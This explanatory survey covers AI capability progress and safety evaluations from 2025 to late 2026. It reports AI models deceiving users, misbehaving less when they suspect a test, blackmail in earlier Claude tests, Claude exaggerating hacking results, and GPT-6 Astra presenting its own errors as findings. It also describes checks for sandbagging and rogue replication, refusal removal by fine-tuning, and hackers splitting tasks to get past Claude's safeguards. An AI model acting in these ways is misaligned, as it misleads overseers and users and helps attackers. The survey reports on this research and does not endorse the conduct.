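The proofs showed little sign of creative insight. Problem 1 describes a triangle of points covered by a set of lines and asks how many of the lines can avoid being parallel to any side of the triangle. A person can notice that one line must cover a whole side, remove it and repeat the argument on the smaller triangle. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models both reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Their reliability impressed Epoch AI, since each model had only one submission per problem and wrote five proofs with no logical gaps.

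Models already on sale were much less reliable. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on competition problems too new to be in their training data, tried several on the same six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 13 points, and none would have won a bronze medal. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, then got the same model to solve five of the problems using a multi-step procedure, though they gave it problem-specific hints on two of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently already had much of the necessary ability, but the experimental models could use it without such help.

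Marcus and Davis thought at the time that it might take years to learn what the result meant for mathematical research. They wrote that the skills Olympiad problems test are sometimes useful in original mathematics but are far from the most important, and that many top scorers have become competent rather than outstanding mathematicians.

### High capability without definitive evidence

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can operate a web browser, run commands and draw on a user's connected accounts. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

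There were some grounds for concern. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that ChatGPT agent answered four out of ten questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. A company that waits for proof of danger may not get it until someone misuses the model, whereas needless safeguards mainly cost the company money and leave some legitimate users without answers. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it applied ASL-3 in May.

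OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August. GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking as "on the cusp" of High in biology, the same phrase OpenAI had used about o3 in April. Its scores had barely changed from o3's. On a virology test run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, gpt-5-thinking scored 41%, o3 scored 42%, and human experts scored 23%. On a test of finding faults in published laboratory procedures, every OpenAI model still scored below the median expert. OpenAI said it applied the High safeguards mainly to prepare for future, possibly more capable updates. The change in label between April and August is therefore poor evidence of a jump in biological ability.

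The safeguards resemble Anthropic's. A fast classifier checks all gpt-5-thinking traffic for biology and sends any related content to a second model, which reasons about whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI can also ban accounts and, in extreme cases, report people to the police. In SecureBio's agent tests, the protected model refused every prompt.

Google reached a comparable point on 1 August, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers. Google reported that the model had triggered the company's early warning for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This warning does not mean that the model had reached the critical level.

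### The worst case for gpt-oss

Classifiers and account bans cannot prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy without them. OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models released two days before GPT-5. Testing whether the models refused dangerous requests would have revealed little about the risk, since users can train refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a well-resourced malicious user could make it.

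They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

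The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. SecureBio's external tests were less reassuring. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological help available but would not substantially advance it.

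This comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. But if developers repeatedly justify releases by arguing that each adds only a little to what is already available, the total can keep rising, and no company can recall weights that people have downloaded. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 avoids this problem only if OpenAI correctly judged that o3 was below High.

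METR, which reviewed the method before the release, focused on that judgement. o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth, on faulty laboratory procedures, seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked for more training data like that test and for extra checks on the test itself. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' abilities. OpenAI said it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones and only partly met the other, stating clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not disclose them.

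An outsider can therefore see how the retrained model scored but not what score would have stopped the release. OpenAI also limited METR's review to changes the company could make within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval, and at the company's request it removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version.

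### METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR also spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking for risks that arise when a model acts on its own. It considered whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, deceive researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive outside human control, which METR calls rogue replication. METR tentatively concluded that all of these were unlikely. It expected this conclusion to hold for further improvements up to about the size of the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

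The main evidence was the time horizon. On the original task set (TH1), METR put gpt-5-thinking's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. The 50% figure may be somewhat low, since METR later found that leaving out seven faulty tasks would raise it by about 28%, to nearly three hours. Even so, the model was far from the reliability that METR thought the dangerous scenarios would need. Speeding up research tenfold, for instance, would require almost full automation, because checking and correcting an AI-written program can easily take a tenth of the time needed to write it. OpenAI's own results support this, with gpt-5-thinking scoring 2% on 20 research and engineering problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for more than a day.

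A low score is reassuring only if the model didn't deliberately underperform. METR used another model to search 789 runs for signs of this and found no clear evidence, although the search found [many cases of cheating], according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). gpt-5-thinking sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly identified METR as the source of the task.

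METR therefore also relied on assurances from OpenAI. The company said it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no technique that would greatly improve the results and no evidence that contradicted them. These answers made METR much more confident than in earlier assessments, but its conclusion would be weaker if one of them was wrong. METR also noted that the dangers it studied can arise while a company uses a model internally, or if someone steals it. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, so it tried to cover the next step in development as well as the finished model.

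OpenAI tried to reduce the dishonesty that testers had found in o3 by giving gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks during training and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. When asked about images that had been left out, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. On impossible coding tasks, the rate fell from 47% to 17%. Apollo Research found covert or deceptive actions in about 4% of gpt-5-thinking's test runs, compared with 8% of o3's. But gpt-5-thinking misbehaved less often in runs where it mentioned being tested, which suggests that it behaves better when it suspects a test. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than these figures indicate.

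### GPT-5 and the plateau argument

Many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024 and hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The model was better than o3 but clearly similar to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. He pointed to elementary mistakes that users found within hours, and argued that such models still fail on problems unlike those in their training data, however much computation companies devote to them.

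The computer scientist Cal Newport made a fuller version of the argument that August in a New Yorker article, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Research published in 2020 had suggested that models would keep improving predictably with size, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm it. Still larger pretraining runs then disappointed. Companies turned to refining existing models after pretraining, including by reasoning training, which Newport compared to souping up a car instead of building a better one. On this view, GPT-5 was the product of many such refinements, and there was no reason to expect them to add up to human-level intelligence. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) similarly described an industry-wide shift from large leaps to incremental gains.

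Benchmark results gave this view some support. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the model did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and that its gain on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, was in line with the existing trend. There was also evidence that benchmarks overstated the models' abilities. In a randomised trial that METR published in July, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own projects when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

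Others, including Obsolete in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* and Zvi (2025) in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, thought that expectations had distorted the verdict. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so users compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4 instead. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. The second increase was smaller but took less than two and a half years, while the first took almost three, so the horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

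Epoch AI also found large gains on other benchmarks, but these are weaker evidence. Models had scored close to the maximum on the older tests, so Epoch had to use different tests for the two periods. For each period, it chose tests that the earlier model had struggled with, which made a large improvement likely in both.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Newport had a good case that pretraining was yielding smaller gains than before. Even ryan_greenblatt, who expected fast progress to continue, agreed that OpenAI had probably not built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model. But the time horizons show that reasoning training had so far made up for this, at least on software tasks. Whether language models can ever reach human-level intelligence is a separate question. One reader of Zvi's article accepted that progress was rapid but had grown more certain that language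 models could not get there.

Greenblatt's view fell between the camps. He estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Despite this faster growth, horizons were still well short of the eight hours he had thought possible by then. He added that most of the speed-up might be a single jump when o3 came out. METR's figures are consistent with this. Horizons rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April to 137 for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about 208 days, which almost exactly matches the historical rate, though with such wide intervals a comparison of two models proves little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later dated a lasting acceleration to 2024.

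Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability that it would do so by 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected horizons to double roughly every 170 days for the next two years, which would make AI capable of two-week tasks around the start of 2028.

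## Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and the evidence on speed, from September 2025

Over the next three months, time horizons on METR's tasks grew faster than Greenblatt had forecast. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Six days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose measured time horizon was more than twice GPT-5's. Tests were also becoming harder to interpret, because models recognised some of them as tests and came close to the top score on others.

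### Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in coding and computer use. It solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 72.7% for Sonnet 4. It also completed 61% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, up from 42%. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 and reported that it behaved much better than earlier models in alignment tests, with less deception and almost no blackmail in scenarios like the one Anthropic had used on Opus 4.

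However, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's system card put the rate at about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, a second AI system that plays the user and invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The rate was 58% in Apollo Research's tests for scheming, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. These figures count only written remarks, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

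Anthropic's researchers investigated how much this recognition mattered. As a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can search for patterns that correspond to a concept. The team found patterns associated with a situation seeming fake or suspicious, and suppressed them while the model worked. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when some of these patterns were suppressed, though generally no more than earlier Claude models. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the improvement in its scores.

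A safety test is useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use. A newer model can appear safer than an older one simply because it is better at spotting tests. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests is only a partial remedy, because the researchers may not have found every pattern involved, and the ones they suppressed may also help the model notice that a real request is suspicious.

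### Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5

Gemini 3 Pro's largest gains were in reasoning. It scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 31.1%, up from its predecessor's 4.9%. Its 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified was slightly below Sonnet 4.5's score. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, but it had set off the early warning for cyberattacks.

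Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and cost a third as much to use as Opus 4.1. It was also harder to show that the model was below Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models because they fell short on a set of AI research tasks, but Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set as the limit for ruling it out.

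Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent. None of them thought Opus 4.5 could fully replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. But they also estimated that it had raised their productivity, with a median gain of 100% and a mean of 220%. A critic quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suspected these numbers were inflated but said Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

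METR (2026) later made a similar criticism of the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and because people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do a researcher's whole job. This objection also applies to the Opus 4.5 decision, since eighteen people can agree that a model could not replace a colleague even if it doubles the output of everyone on the team.

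### A hacking campaign run through Claude Code

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state; China rejected the accusation. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be doing legitimate security testing and by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

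Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as novel or as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. The report included none of the technical traces that defenders normally use to look for the same intruders, so outsiders could not confirm the account. Critics also pointed out that the hackers relied on common, freely available tools, and asked why they would get so much more out of Claude than ordinary users did. Anthropic said Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

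The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the share of the work done by AI, and does not show how much less the group would have achieved without it. Even by the critics' account, a state-linked group had found a commercial agent useful enough to build an operation around it. Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no result in its pre-release tests would have required stronger safeguards against this kind of misuse.

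### How much faster?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes on METR's original tasks (TH1). Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, reached 289 minutes. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.63, to about 147 minutes. They grew by a factor of 5.16, or one doubling every 115 days.

The apparent acceleration is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which easily includes the slower prediction. TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, too few to place an upper limit on what the model could do. ErnestScribbler later found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings widens such intervals by another 14%.

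The size of the gain also depended on the success rate used to measure it. METR put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, against 26 for GPT-5 in August and 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released days earlier. Opus 4.5 completed more of the very long tasks but was hardly more reliable on half-hour ones.

The enlarged task set of January 2026 (TH1.1), which has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, strengthened the case for acceleration. On it, Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose to 60 minutes. Doubling every 196 days from 60 minutes would have put Opus 4.5 at 158 minutes, just below its interval. This does not quite rule out the old rate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is uncertain too. Starting from the top of its interval, 106 minutes, the same rate gives 278 minutes, which is within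 Opus 4.5's interval.

| Period covered | Doubling time, TH1 (days) | Doubling time, TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration reflects METR's choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

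The new set has its own weakness, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR also switched testing software, which alone changed the estimates on the original tasks from 122 to 164 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and from 94 to 78 minutes for o3. A single model's figure can therefore shift this much for reasons unrelated to its ability.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated its time-horizon estimates for recent models. The mistake was in the regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

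Even the corrected figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 surprised forecasters. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 reached half her central estimate within weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the model had nearly saturated the test. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a larger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

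Epoch AI's capabilities index provides a check on the speed of progress that does not depend on METR's tasks. It combines results from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models' scores had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. On this evidence, progress sped up before the 2025 releases, around the time companies were developing the first reasoning models.

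The index shows no obvious second acceleration among public models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2026, scored 166. That is a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in a little over a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI had already measured.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Higher benchmark scores do not necessarily make people faster. In a METR trial published in July 2025, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.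 The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The result is compatible with a 56-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These programmers knew their projects very well, the projects had high and often unwritten standards, and checking and repairing a nearly correct answer can take longer than the time it saves. METR did not claim that the finding applied to less experienced programmers, unfamiliar code or later models. The participants also misjudged the direction of the effect, which may be the more lasting lesson and is a reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's.

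METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Both estimates probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part.

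METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considered its data too weak to show by how much, and began to redesign the experiment. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as an alternative. Counting lines of code is not a reliable substitute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

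### METR's findings of November 2026

In their capability update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time for horizons at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the old doubling time of 196 days. The new figure is close to the 115 days implied by the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so the faster growth of 2025 was not the result of one lucky measurement.

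The models were weaker on tasks that require judgement and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they were improving. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier, although METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

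METR had published a more direct study of AI research two weeks earlier. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

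The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytical choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

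Much also depends on Mythos Preview, which scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for it, in which case the jump could be temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that with public models alone, one can still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR added to the chart rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well, which is a milder acceleration than METR's.

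METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

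Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published benchmark results alone support an acceleration at Anthropic but leave its size very uncertain.

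In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

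### Tests on real work

Data from inside other companies point to shorter time horizons and slower growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's published figures for their models' performance on employees' own tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

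Naam's comparison has weak points. He derived the METR-style figures from Epoch AI's index because METR's own tasks could no longer measure such long horizons. He also discusses the objection that some tasks employees assign may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success.

Familiarity with the work could explain more of the gap. METR's contractors are newcomers to the tasks they are timed on. If the companies instead timed people who know the work, that alone could make their horizons several times shorter. It would not explain the slower growth, which is the more important part of Naam's argument, although four months of data from one company is a short record. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

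In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus discounts the recent gains for a different reason, attributing much of the progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. This distinction matters for explaining the gains, but an agent that works better because of its tools is still more capable, for both useful and harmful purposes.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small budget that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures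 as a key finding about the models. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff now partly automate it.

The next round, in November, included newer versions of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, no model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, accept their first attempt and choose their own output over better work by people.
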